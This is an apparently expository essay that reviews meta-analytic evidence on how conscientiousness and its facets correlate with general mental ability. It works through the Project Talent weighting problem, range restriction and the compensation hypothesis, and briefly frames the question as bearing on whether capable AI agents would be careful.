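# Conscientiousness and cognitive ability in people, and what their independence says about careful AI

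## The two traits and three meanings of "independent"

Conscientiousness and general mental ability are two of the most studied differences between people. Conscientiousness is a personality trait. People who have more of it are more organised, dependable and self-disciplined, and tend to think before they act. General mental ability is what different cognitive tests measure in common, roughly what people call intelligence. Both help predict how well people do their jobs. Yet researchers who measure both in the same people find that conscientious people are, on average, about as intelligent as everyone else.

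That finding bears on a question about artificial intelligence. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, would need a good deal of skill to cause a catastrophe. If ability and care are independent in people, as psychologists usually put it, then that skill seems to be weaker evidence that the agent would not cause one by accident. How much weaker depends on what psychologists mean by "independent", which can be at least three different things.

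### Conscientiousness

Psychologists mostly measure conscientiousness with questionnaires, in which people rate how well short statements describe them. In the 120-item inventory that Johnson (2014) presented in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, the statements for conscientiousness include "Carry out my plans", "Keep my promises" and "Work hard". Agreeing with others, such as "Waste my time" and "Leave a mess in my room", lowers a person's score.

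Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the most widely used classification of personality, which grew out of studies of the adjectives people use to describe character. The other four are extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (a proneness to negative emotion) and openness to experience. Each of the five is a broad domain containing narrower traits. In *Between Facets and Domains*, DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007) analysed 75 narrow scales completed by 481 American adults and found that every domain splits into two "aspects". For conscientiousness these are industriousness ("Finish what I start") and orderliness ("Keep things tidy"). On the questionnaire they then built, the two aspects correlated at just under .4, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so plenty of hard workers are untidy.

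Facets are the level below aspects, and they differ between inventories. Johnson's has six for conscientiousness: self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline and cautiousness. Costantini (2015) counts up to ten across the literature, of which four recur consistently: industriousness, impulse control, orderliness and responsibility. The Big Five Inventory-2, another common questionnaire, has only three. *New wine in an old bottle?*, a study of the trait grit, lists them as organization, productiveness and responsibility, none of which is about caution. So two studies of "conscientiousness" can measure rather different mixtures of facets.

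Honest answers to some of the statements also depend partly on how capable a person is, or believes they are. Two examples are "Excel in what I do" and "Complete tasks successfully", both in Johnson's self-efficacy facet. All the answers are also self-descriptions. When acquaintances rated 160 people who had taken the longer, 300-item version of the inventory, their ratings correlated at .42 with the conscientiousness scores. The correlation was .57 for orderliness and only .28 for cautiousness, perhaps because acquaintances can more easily see whether someone's room is messy than whether they think before acting.

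### General mental ability

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, though the top scorer on one was not always the top scorer on the next. According to *What Is Intelligence?*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, Spearman explained both findings by proposing that every task draws on a general ability, which he called g, and on skills specific to that task.

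Later work added many layers between the general factor and the single skill, but the positive correlations have held up. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones (2023) estimate that the general factor accounts for about half of what broad batteries of tests have in common, so two people with the same general ability can be good at quite different things. The definition they quote, from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The correlations do not show why the general factor exists. Stanek and Ones attribute it both to abilities that strengthen one another (someone who reasons well picks up more knowledge) and to shared features of brain development.

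### What people can do and what they do

Planning appears in definitions of both traits. General mental ability includes being able to plan, and *Personality Construct Definitions*, by Stanek and Ones, quotes a description of conscientious people as "task- and goal-directed" and "planful". These definitions don't conflict, because a person can be very good at planning but seldom bother to do it.

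In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Lee Cronbach drew the general distinction between tests of maximum performance, which show how well people do at their best, and tests of typical performance, which show what they do from day to day. Ability tests measure maximum performance, as Klehe and Latham (2008) explain in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*. Personality questionnaires are meant to measure typical performance. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli later applied the distinction to job performance. They held that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, have been told to try their hardest, and need to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone makes an effort under those conditions, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly due to ability.

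The evidence broadly fits. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, gave 138 people an Internet-search task and found that effort rose significantly under maximum conditions. Klehe and Latham studied 167 business students whose classmates rated their teamwork, once for typical behaviour and once for a five-day stretch under maximum conditions. Ability and motivation both predicted typical teamwork, but only ability predicted teamwork under maximum conditions. The study was small and covered one sort of behaviour, and only 79 of the students supplied motivation data. But Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled many studies and also found ability more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. They found a correlation of .42 between the two kinds of performance, so how well someone does at their best is a fairly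 poor guide to how well they usually do.

This matters especially for care. A driving examiner who sits beside a candidate for half an hour learns whether the candidate can check the mirrors, but not whether they will still do it in three years when they are late for work.

Personality and intelligence overlap somewhat. *Intelligence and Personality* (2019), a handbook chapter, criticises three dichotomies that psychologists often use to separate the two. It places the strongest overlap in Intellect, a part of openness that covers people's intellectual engagement and their view of their own intelligence.

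### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written r, is calculated by rescaling two sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying each person's two scores together, and averaging the products. It runs from −1 to 1. Stanek and Ones use benchmarks from Funder and Ozer on which .05 is very small, .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large. Because r measures only straight-line relations, it could be zero even if the most careful people had middling ability and less careful people had low or high ability.

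Meta-analysis pools the correlations from many studies, so the quirks of any one sample or questionnaire matter less. *Of Anchors & Sails* draws on 60,690 correlations between personality traits and cognitive abilities, from about two million people. A good meta-analysis also estimates how much the true relation varies from study to study, because an average near zero could result from a positive relation in some settings and a negative one in others.

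Random error in questionnaires and tests pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that is not error. For example, Johnson reports that the scales of the 300-item inventory correlated at .73 on average with those of the older inventory they imitate, and that the two sets had average reliabilities of .80 and .75. The square root of .80 × .75 is about .77, so the corrected correlation is .94. The correction adds less to smaller correlations. With the same reliabilities, .05 becomes .06 and zero does not change.

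Range restriction occurs when the people in a study have already been selected in a way that narrowed their differences. If a firm hires only top scorers on an ability test, its staff differ little in ability, so ability will correlate weakly with their performance even if it matters a great deal among applicants. Selection can also create correlations. If a firm hires anyone who is either brilliant or diligent, its brilliant employees will tend to be less diligent than the rest, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants.

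### Three claims under one word

When researchers report that conscientiousness and general mental ability are independent, they may mean that the two are uncorrelated across people, so knowing someone's ability doesn't help in guessing how conscientious they are. They may instead mean that each trait adds information about some outcome, such as job performance, that the other does not supply, which psychologists call incremental validity. Or they may mean that the traits have different causes, so one can change while the other stays the same.

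People slide between these easily, and the slide is not harmless.

The first meaning concerns prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that ability correlates with job performance at .40 and diligence at .30. If the two traits are uncorrelated, their squared correlations add up (.16 + .09 = .25), and the best combination of the two correlates with performance at .50. If they instead correlate at .44, the figure Klehe and Latham found for ability and motivation, the combination reaches only about .42, so diligence still adds something, but much less. Two traits can therefore each improve prediction even when they are correlated. And a trait that is uncorrelated with ability normally adds nothing if it is also unrelated to job performance.

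The inference from "uncorrelated" to "separately caused" matters most for the question about AI, but it is invalid. For example, in a hypothetical world, only two things affect ability and care. Sleeping well adds 10 points to both. Attending a school that drills pupils for speed adds 10 points to ability and takes 10 off care, because the pupils learn to answer fast without checking their work. Everyone starts at 100 for ability and 50 for care.

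| Person | Sleeps well | Speed school | Ability | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | 100 | 50 |
| Ben | yes | no | 110 | 60 |
| Chloe | no | yes | 110 | 40 |
| Dev | yes | yes | 120 | 50 |

The correlation between ability and care in these four people is exactly zero, yet the two traits share all their causes. If Ana starts sleeping well, both her scores go up, and no available change would move only one of them. Better sleep raises both traits, but schooling moves them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel across the group. Among people with the same schooling, the traits are clearly linked. Ben scores higher than Ana on both, and Dev scores higher than Chloe on both.

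Cancelling of this kind happens in real data. DeYoung and colleagues found almost no correlation between orderliness and neuroticism, under .10 in both of their samples. But orderly people also tend to be industrious, and industrious people tend to be less neurotic. When the researchers held industriousness constant, orderliness and neuroticism correlated positively, at .24 among students and .20 in the community sample. Between two equally hard workers, the tidier one is likely to be somewhat more anxious or irritable. A correlation near zero can therefore hide a link between two traits, though this link doesn't establish that they share a cause.

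A zero correlation can also mislead about causes because this kind of research studies how people differ from one another. Wilhelm and Schroeders, in *Intelligence*, contrast this with the more usual project in cognitive psychology of describing how thinking works in everyone. A condition that everyone meets cannot show up as a difference. Taking care surely requires some minimum of memory and foresight, but if every adult in a sample has that minimum, ability above it may have no relation to care, and the correlation won't show what happens below it.

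A correlation also doesn't prove that two traits share causes, since selection can make unrelated traits correlate, as it did at the firm that hired people who were either brilliant or diligent. Evidence about causes has to come from other sources, such as twin studies, or brain injuries and training that change one trait but not the other.

### Carefulness

Carefulness is the trait that matters for accidents. It is the tendency to take reasonable trouble to foresee and avoid errors and harm while acting. It differs from competence, since a careful trainee nurse may double-check every dose and still miss a drug interaction that nobody taught her about, while an experienced nurse may carelessly skip the check because nothing has gone wrong so far. It also differs from reluctance to act, since a careful surgeon does operate.

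Conscientiousness, and specifically its cautiousness facet, is the obvious candidate for measuring this. Stanek and Ones define cautiousness as a tendency to think carefully before acting and to avoid breaking rules or norms. But the match is loose. All four cautiousness statements in Johnson's short inventory are about haste, such as "Rush into things" and "Make rash decisions", and agreeing with them lowers the score. None is about checking one's work or about harm to other people.

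Cautiousness is not very central to conscientiousness either. When Johnson analysed answers to the 300-item inventory from more than 300,000 people, cautiousness had a loading (its correlation with the underlying factor) of .49 on conscientiousness, against .82 for achievement-striving. Its loading on extraversion was nearly as strong, at −.45, so a low cautiousness score may partly reflect an outgoing temperament. Someone could earn a high overall conscientiousness score by working hard, keeping promises and tidying up, while seldom stopping to ask what might go wrong. Until someone tests whether people with high scores make fewer mistakes and cause less harm, we can't conclude anything about carefulness from a zero correlation between conscientiousness and ability.

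## How strongly conscientiousness and its parts correlate with ability

In six meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023, the correlation between conscientiousness and general mental ability ranged from −.04 to .02. This result is well supported. Some narrower traits within conscientiousness do correlate with ability, but the largest of those correlations comes mostly from one 1960 survey of American high-school students.

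### The whole trait

The psychologists Ackerman and Heggestad made an early attempt to pool the evidence in 1997. They found a correlation of .02 between conscientiousness and general ability among 4,850 people, according to *Facets of Conscientiousness and their Differential Relationships with Cognitive Ability Factors* (Rikoon, Brenneman and colleagues, 2016). They also found that conscientiousness correlated at −.05 with fluid ability, which is skill at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, and at .08 with crystallized ability, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Only 401 people contributed to the crystallized figure.

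Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) report in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "conscientiousness"?* that Poropat (2009) found a correlation of −.03 between conscientiousness and cognitive ability. The table that Rikoon and colleagues compiled also includes von Stumm, Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic (2011), who found −.04 across 12 studies.

Anglim and colleagues (2022) analyzed a larger body of data, covering 272 studies and 162,636 people in total. They used only four families of questionnaire, which divide each broad trait into defined facets or aspects, so they could pool results for whole traits, single facets and even single statements. Erceg and colleagues report the study's correlation between conscientiousness and ability as −.02. The correlation for openness, the Big Five trait most closely related to intelligence, was .20.

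*Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023) pooled 81 studies and found correlations of .02 with overall ability, −.06 with fluid ability and −.06 with crystallized ability. The overall correlation is positive even though the correlations with both main components of ability are negative, probably because different studies measured different abilities, so the three averages don't cover the same people.

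The estimate from the largest sample comes from Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality-Intelligence Relations*, an appendix to *Of Anchors & Sails*. They sorted the measures in their database into 79 personality traits and 97 abilities, then ran a separate meta-analysis for each of the 3,543 pairings with usable data. Conscientiousness and general mental ability correlated at .01 across 369 samples containing 345,165 people. They corrected this correlation for random error in the questionnaires and tests but not for range restriction, which could matter and needs separate treatment.

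The later reviews presumably reused many of the studies in the earlier ones, so these six results are not independent. But the reviewers chose their studies by different rules and corrected them in different ways, and the average correlation stayed close to zero.

The correlation varies a good deal between settings, although Stanek and Ones estimate its average precisely, at .01 with a 90% confidence interval of .00 to .02. Their 80% credibility interval is much wider, from −.11 to .13. It estimates where the middle 80% of true correlations lie, after allowing for chance differences between samples. So in some groups the more conscientious people are slightly less able, and in others slightly more.

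Single studies range even more widely. Moutafi, Furnham and Paltiel (2004) found −.26 among 201 people, and Ciarrochi, Heaven and Skinner (2012) found .16 among 420 adolescents. When Rikoon and colleagues pooled the individual studies in their table, leaving out the earlier meta-analyses, they got −.07. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* tested for an effect of sample type and found no support for one. Such an effect could make the average an artefact of who took the tests, since several of the most negative results came from job applicants.

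The correlation also depends on which ability the researchers tested. Stanek and Ones report −.14 between conscientiousness and fluid ability, from 81,840 people. This is more than twice the size of the two other pooled estimates, −.05 and −.06. Their own correlations for three narrower reasoning skills, each based on more people, were also weaker, at −.05 for working out a rule from examples, −.06 for reasoning step by step from given rules, and −.05 for reasoning with quantities. I therefore consider about −.05 the safer figure for reasoning.

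At the other end of the range, conscientious people did somewhat better on tests of quick, simple arithmetic, with a correlation of .25. That figure varied widely, with a credibility interval from .02 to .47. Practice and steady effort may explain the correlation, and *Of Anchors & Sails* does link conscientiousness to abilities that involve structure, procedures and practice. The correlation with general ability is near zero partly because general ability is a mixture of abilities, and conscientiousness correlates positively with some and negatively with others.

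### How small the correlation is

If both traits follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, the share of people in the abler half of the population who are also in the more conscientious half is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. We can write each person's conscientiousness as r times their ability plus √(1 − r²) times Z, where Z is a normally distributed score unrelated to ability. If we plot everyone with ability on one axis and Z on the other, the points form a round cloud. One straight line through its centre separates the abler half of people from the rest, and another separates the more conscientious half from the rest.

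When r is zero, the two lines cross at right angles. People who are above average on both traits then fill a 90-degree wedge, which is 50% of the 180 degrees filled by people of above-average ability. A positive correlation tilts one of the lines and widens the wedge by arcsin(r), while a negative one narrows it. At r = .32, the wedge widens by 18.7 degrees to 108.7 degrees, which is 60.4% of 180.

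If the correlation between conscientiousness and ability is −.02, as Anglim and colleagues found, about 494 of every 1,000 people in the half with higher ability would also be in the more conscientious half. If it is .01, as Stanek and Ones found, about 503 would be. With no correlation, the expected number is 500. An employer who hired at random from the higher-ability half would get practically the same mix of conscientious and unconscientious people as one who ignored ability.

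Even at the ends of the credibility interval, the numbers are only about 465 and 541.

The correlation also gives a best guess of how conscientious an unusually able person is. Suppose someone is two standard deviations above average in ability, roughly the top 2%. With a correlation of .01, the best guess is that they are 0.02 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, a difference nobody would notice. With a correlation of .32, the best guess would be 0.64 standard deviations, which people might well notice. Even then, about four in ten people in the abler half would be below average on the other trait.

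### Looking below the broad trait

A near-zero correlation between conscientiousness and ability could mean that each of the trait's parts, or facets, is unrelated to ability, or that some rise with ability while others fall. The facets are worth examining separately because Anglim and colleagues found that, across all the personality traits they studied, facets explained more than twice as much of the variation in intelligence as the broad traits did.

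In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones report that the parts of conscientiousness differ considerably in how they correlate with general mental ability. Industriousness correlated at .32, one of the strongest correlations between personality and ability in their database. Dependability, the tendency to be responsible and dutiful, correlated at .16. Cautiousness correlated at −.08, in data from 380,929 people.

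Orderliness correlated at only −.06 with general ability, but somewhat more strongly with particular kinds of reasoning: −.12 for finding a rule from examples, −.09 for reasoning from given rules and −.17 for reasoning with quantities. However, on tests of fluid ability broadly defined, Stanek and Ones found a small positive correlation with orderliness, .07, from 32,898 people. The chapter's discussion leaves out this exception.

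Stanek and Ones suggest that the mixed results for the whole trait probably reflect the different relations of its two aspects, industriousness and orderliness. To see how that would work, suppose that a conscientiousness score is the sum of two equally weighted parts. One part correlates with ability at r₁ and the other at r₂, and the parts correlate with each other at r₁₂. The total score then correlates with ability at

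(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂).

If r₁ is .20 and r₂ is −.20, the numerator is zero, so the total doesn't correlate with ability, however strongly the parts correlate with each other. Anyone who looked only at the total would miss both correlations. An employer who selected people by their total score would learn nothing about their ability, although selecting for the first part alone would raise their average ability and selecting for the second alone would lower it.

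This doesn't work with the actual figures. DeYoung and colleagues found that the two aspects correlate at just under .4. Putting .32, −.06 and .4 into the formula gives a correlation of about .16 for the whole trait, whereas Stanek and Ones found .01. Real questionnaires don't weight the two aspects exactly equally, but the negative correlation for orderliness is far too weak to cancel .32 under any ordinary weighting.

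It is also hard to see why industriousness would correlate with general ability at .32 when achievement and persistence each correlated with it at only .04. These are the facets one would expect to behave most like industriousness, since they cover striving for success and sticking at things.

### Project Talent

Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960, explains both puzzles. Most of the participants whose data produced the .32 correlation took part in that survey, and none of those whose data produced the .01 correlation did.

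Meta-analysts usually weight each study by its sample size, as *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains. Larger samples give steadier estimates, so this is sensible when the samples are of broadly similar size, but it works less well when one sample is much larger than all the others together. The analysis of industriousness and general ability covered 89 samples with 383,960 people, of whom 354,546 came from Project Talent, so that one sample had 92% of the weight.

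Stanek and Ones knew about the problem and repeated all their analyses without Project Talent. The table compares their main results with those reported in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023). All figures are correlations with general mental ability, corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | All samples | Without Project Talent | People, without Project Talent | 80% credibility interval, without Project Talent |
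|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (whole trait) | .01 | .01 | 345,165 | −.11 to .13 |
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 | 29,414 | −.11 to .36 |
| Orderliness | −.06 | −.06 | 27,324 | −.22 to .11 |
| Achievement | .04 | .04 | 69,656 | −.10 to .18 |
| Persistence | .04 | .04 | 27,551 | −.08 to .17 |
| Dependability | .16 | .16 | 31,994 | −.08 to .40 |
| Cautiousness | −.08 | .03 | 26,382 | −.09 to .15 |
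| Order | .17 | −.03 | 35,457 | −.13 to .07 |
| Procrastination avoidance | −.05 | −.05 | 2,836 | −.16 to .07 |

Removing Project Talent changes three of the nine correlations, all substantially. Industriousness falls from .32 to .13, and cautiousness and order change sign, one of them going from .17 to −.03. The appendix describes these results as tending to be "more muted", which understates the changes of sign.

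The two averages imply that the correlation between industriousness and ability was about .34 in Project Talent, compared with .13 in the 88 other samples.

Project Talent also made the result look more consistent than it was. *Of Anchors & Sails* calls the relation between industriousness and ability "robust" because the lower end of its credibility interval is .23. But that interval was calculated almost entirely from one sample, so it can't show much variation between samples. Across the other 88 samples, the credibility interval runs from −.11 to .36. The average is still clearly positive, with a confidence interval from .09 to .16, but in some settings the relation may be absent or slightly negative.

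With .13 in place of .32, the formula gives a correlation of about .04 for the whole trait, much closer to the .01 that Stanek and Ones found. Some cancelling therefore does occur, but between two small numbers.

Including Project Talent changes the results for knowledge tests even more. In the full analysis, Stanek and Ones found that cautious people knew slightly less about almost everything. Cautiousness correlated at −.14 with general verbal information, −.12 with vocabulary and −.10 with reading comprehension. Without Project Talent, these correlations become positive, at .09, .07 and .13. For some subjects, including business and the arts and humanities, Project Talent was the only source of data.

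*Of Anchors & Sails* speculates that people learn more by taking chances, or that people who reason less well become cautious to compensate. If the pattern appears in only one survey, neither idea has much to explain. There is stronger evidence that cautious people do slightly worse at reasoning from given rules. That correlation was −.14 among 12,720 people in 38 samples, none of them from Project Talent.

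The correlations between industriousness and knowledge shrink in the same way. Industriousness's correlation with verbal ability drops from .33 to .11, and with vocabulary from .26 to −.02. Its correlation with the ability to find a rule from examples drops from .13 to −.04.

Project Talent's result could still be right. The study was large and representative, while many of the other samples probably consist of students, job applicants and other preselected groups. Range restriction in those samples might well have reduced the correlations. If I had to choose one study of industriousness and ability in American teenagers, I would choose Project Talent.

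But this is a single study of one age group in one country. It also predates today's Big Five questionnaires by decades, so Stanek and Ones had to match its scales to modern traits. A scale they classed as industriousness may have included some statements that able students were more likely to endorse for other reasons. *Of Anchors & Sails* acknowledges, in discussing order, that it is hard to tell whether other studies would find the same relations. The better estimate of the correlation between industriousness and ability in general is .13, and even that may be too high.

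Other evidence gives little support for a link between industriousness and ability. Erceg and colleagues tested 477 people and found a correlation of −.06 between industriousness and IQ. The correlations with IQ were .02 for orderliness, −.07 for perfectionism and −.04 for conscientiousness as a whole. In a sample of that size, all of these are compatible with zero, but a true correlation of .32 for industriousness would have been very hard to miss. They also report that no facet of conscientiousness correlated with IQ above .05 in the meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* tested six facets and found statistically significant correlations for only two, order and achievement striving.

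Dependability is a more convincing exception to the near-zero rule. Its correlation of .16 with ability comes from 81 samples, none of them from Project Talent. At that correlation, about 55% of people in the upper half for ability are also in the upper half for dependability. The link seems to have more to do with knowledge than with reasoning, since Stanek and Ones report correlations of .24 for verbal ability but −.07 for fluid ability. Dutiful pupils might build larger vocabularies by doing their homework, though a correlation can't establish that.

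The estimate is an average over very different results. Its credibility interval, from −.08 to .40, is the widest in the table. Rikoon and colleagues cite two studies that show the disagreement. Luciano and colleagues (2006) examined six facets in Australian twins and found that only dutifulness and competence were significantly associated with ability. The competence facet measures how capable people say they are, so its correlation is less surprising. Djapo and colleagues (2011) measured "rule-consciousness", which sounds very similar to dutifulness, in 105 people and found correlations of −.24 with fluid ability and −.25 with vocabulary.

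The results for order and orderliness are a similar reason for caution. Order correlated with fluid ability at −.32, in 43,299 people, while orderliness correlated with it at .07, even though *Of Anchors & Sails* treats order as a facet of the broader aspect orderliness. Neither figure includes data from Project Talent. Stanek and Ones take other contrasts between the two traits as evidence that they are distinct. It seems at least as likely that the two estimates differ because they draw on different questionnaires and different kinds of people. If so, sorting the questionnaires differently could shift the correlation for any single facet by .1 or more, and the small differences between facets in the table don't mean much.

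### A study of cautious students

Researchers can avoid these problems by giving the same people all the questionnaires and tests. Rikoon and colleagues did this with 722 students at 14 American colleges and universities. The students answered 113 of the 117 statements about conscientiousness that an earlier team had assembled, and the researchers scored 66 of those statements, divided among eight facets. The students also took 15 timed tests covering five kinds of ability, from vocabulary and arithmetic to imagining how a flat piece of paper would fold into a solid shape.

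Of all the facets, cautiousness had the strongest correlation with general ability, at .22. This is the opposite of what Stanek and Ones found in their full analysis. Sampling error can't easily explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly .15 to .29. Cautiousness correlated positively with all five kinds of ability, from .12 for the fluent retrieval of words to .22 for crystallized ability.

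| Facet | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Cautiousness | .22 |
| Perfectionism | .14 |
| Control | .12 |
| Industriousness | .10 |
| Perseverance | .08 |
| Task planning | .07 |
| Tidiness | −.02 |
| Procrastination refrainment | −.14 |
| Conscientiousness (whole trait) | .09 |

The negative figure for procrastination refrainment means that more able students tended to procrastinate more. Rikoon and colleagues point out that procrastination, perfectionism and caution all involve not hurrying, and suggest that more able people may live at a slower pace because they don't need to rush. They call this suggestion speculative, and it doesn't fit well with the weak result for control, the facet that contains most of their statements about rushing.

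Everyone in this study answered all the questions, so it can fairly test how facets combine into a total. With eight equally weighted facets, the formula becomes the sum of their correlations with ability divided by √(8 + 56m), where m is the average correlation between facets, here about .43. The eight correlations sum to .57, so the formula gives .10, close to the reported .09 for the whole trait. The total hides a range of .36 between the highest and lowest facet correlations. The near-cancelling that Stanek and Ones had in mind is possible, but in this group the positive correlations outweighed the negative ones.

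Cautiousness correlates with ability at .22 here but at .03 in the 71 samples without Project Talent, probably in part because of how the statements are worded. Johnson's cautiousness statements are about haste. Rikoon and colleagues put statements of that kind in a separate facet, control, which correlated with ability at .12. Their cautiousness facet contains statements such as "I look at the facts", "I choose my words with care" and "I avoid mistakes". A person who reasons well has some grounds to agree with these, whatever their temperament.

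In the same students, cautiousness correlated with openness at .47, and openness correlated with ability at .36. Openness includes a liking for ideas and thinking, so the cautiousness score may partly reflect how thoughtful the students considered themselves. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, holding openness constant reduces the correlation between cautiousness and ability from .22 to about .06. The correlation between control and ability stays at about .12, because control was almost unrelated to openness.

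This calculation suggests that the .22 has as much to do with seeing oneself as a thinker as with avoiding haste. It isn't conclusive, because if intellectual engagement is part of what makes people think before they act, holding openness constant removes part of caution itself.

The setting may also have affected the results. The students received the tests through an emailed link, chose when to take them and earned a small cash payment, so the more careful ones may have tried harder. Rikoon and colleagues raise this possibility, which also applies to the whole-trait correlation.

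The three estimates of the correlation between cautiousness and ability are −.08, almost entirely from Project Talent; .03, from the remaining samples; and .22, from one group of students tested with an unusual set of statements. I would put the most weight on .03 because it draws on the widest range of samples. At that value, a cautious person is about as likely as anyone else to be in the top half for ability. The estimate's credibility interval runs from −.09 to .15, so the correlation could be slightly negative or slightly positive depending on the people and the questionnaire.

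## Whether the near-zero correlation is an artefact

Most of the studies behind the near-zero correlation compare an ability test with a conscientiousness questionnaire, and many recruited students or job applicants. Perhaps more able people are more conscientious, but who took part or how they answered hides the link. It is also possible that less able people make themselves more conscientious to keep up. That would be a real effect of one trait on the other, but it could also cancel out a positive link.

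Selection and how people rate themselves could hide a positive correlation, though probably not one much above .15. Low effort on ability tests, by contrast, makes the correlation look more positive than it is.

### Compensation

Moutafi, Furnham and Paltiel proposed the compensation account in 2004 to explain a correlation of −.26 that they had found between conscientiousness and abstract reasoning among 201 people. They found no significant correlation with verbal reasoning. As Friedrich and Schütz (2025) describe the account in *Changes in conscientiousness during adolescence*, people with high fluid ability can manage most mental tasks without being especially organised, while people with less have to be thorough and persistent to reach the same standard and become more conscientious over time.

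Larger samples gave weaker correlations. Moutafi, Furnham and Crump (2006) tested 2,658 people and found that fluid ability correlated negatively with three facets of conscientiousness: order, self-discipline and deliberation. People could plausibly use these to make up for weak reasoning, and deliberation is close to what other inventories call cautiousness. But the correlation for the whole trait was only −.11, according to Rikoon and colleagues' table, and an earlier study of 900 people found −.14. The smallest of the three samples produced the largest correlation, which often means chance inflated it.

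An attempt to repeat the 2004 result failed, but the study was too small to be strong evidence. In *Personality-intelligence interface*, an Edinburgh thesis, fifty people took three tests of ability and answered sixty questions covering six facets of conscientiousness. None of the facets correlated with any of the tests. But with fifty people, a true correlation of −.26 would reach statistical significance only slightly more than half the time, and the study also did not find the well-established link between openness and intelligence.

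Studies that test people only once can't show whether compensation occurs, because the hypothesis is about change. Friedrich and Schütz therefore used data on 7,122 German pupils from all types of school. The pupils took tests of reasoning and perceptual speed in the fifth and ninth grades, and rated their own conscientiousness three times, at ages 12–13, 14–15 and 18–19. If compensation occurs, conscientiousness should increase more over time in pupils who reason less well.

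In early adolescence, between the first two ratings, pupils with higher reasoning scores gained less in conscientiousness. Perceptual speed predicted this change only among boys, and neither test predicted changes after age 14 or 15. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, since final exams and first jobs ought to increase the need to compensate for lower ability. When the researchers separated pupils who left school after the ninth or tenth grade from those who stayed, the effect was not significant in either group.

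The correlations in the same data are small. Fifth-grade reasoning correlated with conscientiousness at −.03 in the first rating, −.11 in the second and −.05 in the third. The first two ratings used two statements, one about being thorough and one about being lazy, and had a reliability of about .5. Correcting for measurement error would strengthen the −.11 to roughly −.19 and the −.05 to −.09. So there may well be some compensation at 14, but most of it seems to have faded by 18.

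Evidence from later life does not support the compensation hypothesis. Friedrich and Schütz cite studies in which older people with higher or better-preserved ability lost less conscientiousness than others, although failing health could lower both. In *The personality-intelligence interface*, Gow, Whiteman and colleagues compared the personalities of almost 500 people in old age with their intelligence at 11 and 79. Of the Big Five traits, they report that emotional stability and intellect were significantly related to intelligence. If people had spent their lives compensating for lower ability, conscientiousness should have been negatively related to intelligence too.

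Ability might also make people more conscientious. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing*, describe a proposal by Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham that success at intellectual tasks encourages conscientious behaviour by rewarding it. One bright pupil who is praised for an essay may work harder on the next, while another may learn that they can start the night before and still do well. If both effects occur, the correlation is near zero partly because they offset each other.

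### Selection

Murray, Johnson and colleagues argued in 2014 that the negative correlations come from studying selected groups, such as students and managers. Selection can make unrelated traits negatively correlated. If a firm hires only people who are brilliant or diligent, for example, everyone it hires who isn't brilliant will be diligent.

The effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose that a university ranks applicants by the sum of two scores, ability (A) and conscientiousness (C), and admits the top half. Among applicants, the scores are unrelated and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

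The calculation is easiest with the sum and the difference of the scores, both divided by √2 to keep their variance at 1:

S = (A + C)/√2 and D = (A − C)/√2.

Among applicants, S and D are unrelated too, and admission depends only on S, so the variance of D stays at 1. But the top half of a normal distribution is much narrower than the whole, so the variance of S falls to 1 − 2/π, about .36. Among admitted students, A and C each have a variance of (.36 + 1)/2 = .68. Their covariance, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, is (.36 − 1)/2 = −.32. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −.47.

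The calculation also works in reverse. If A and C correlated at .47 among applicants, they would be uncorrelated among students. A researcher who tested only students would conclude that ability and conscientiousness were unrelated.

Real universities and employers also respond to money, luck, connections and interests, and they see ability and conscientiousness only indirectly. If ability correlates with the admission score at a and conscientiousness at c, selection lowers the covariance between the two traits by k × a × c, where k is the share of the variance in admission scores that selection removes. When the top half is admitted, k is .64. The table shows the correlation that selection would create between two unrelated traits.

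| Who gets in | Admission depends only on the two traits, equally | Each trait correlates with the admission score at .4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | −.17 | −.05 |
| Top 50% | −.47 | −.11 |
| Top 10% | −.71 | −.15 |

The right-hand column is more realistic, and its figures are close to many reported negative correlations. Selection could therefore explain a correlation of −.11 among job applicants, but it does not easily explain one of −.26.

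Murray and colleagues tested their argument on one group of adolescents and one of adults. They calculated the correlations in each full group, then recalculated them after removing everyone below a certain level of performance to imitate selection. According to Friedrich and Schütz, most correlations were positive or not significant both before and after the removal. Only one turned negative, between ability and achievement striving among senior professionals. Friedrich and Schütz take this as evidence that selective sampling did not produce the earlier negative results. The result suggests that ordinary selection is far weaker than in the university example, although an effect of a few hundredths could easily have gone unnoticed.

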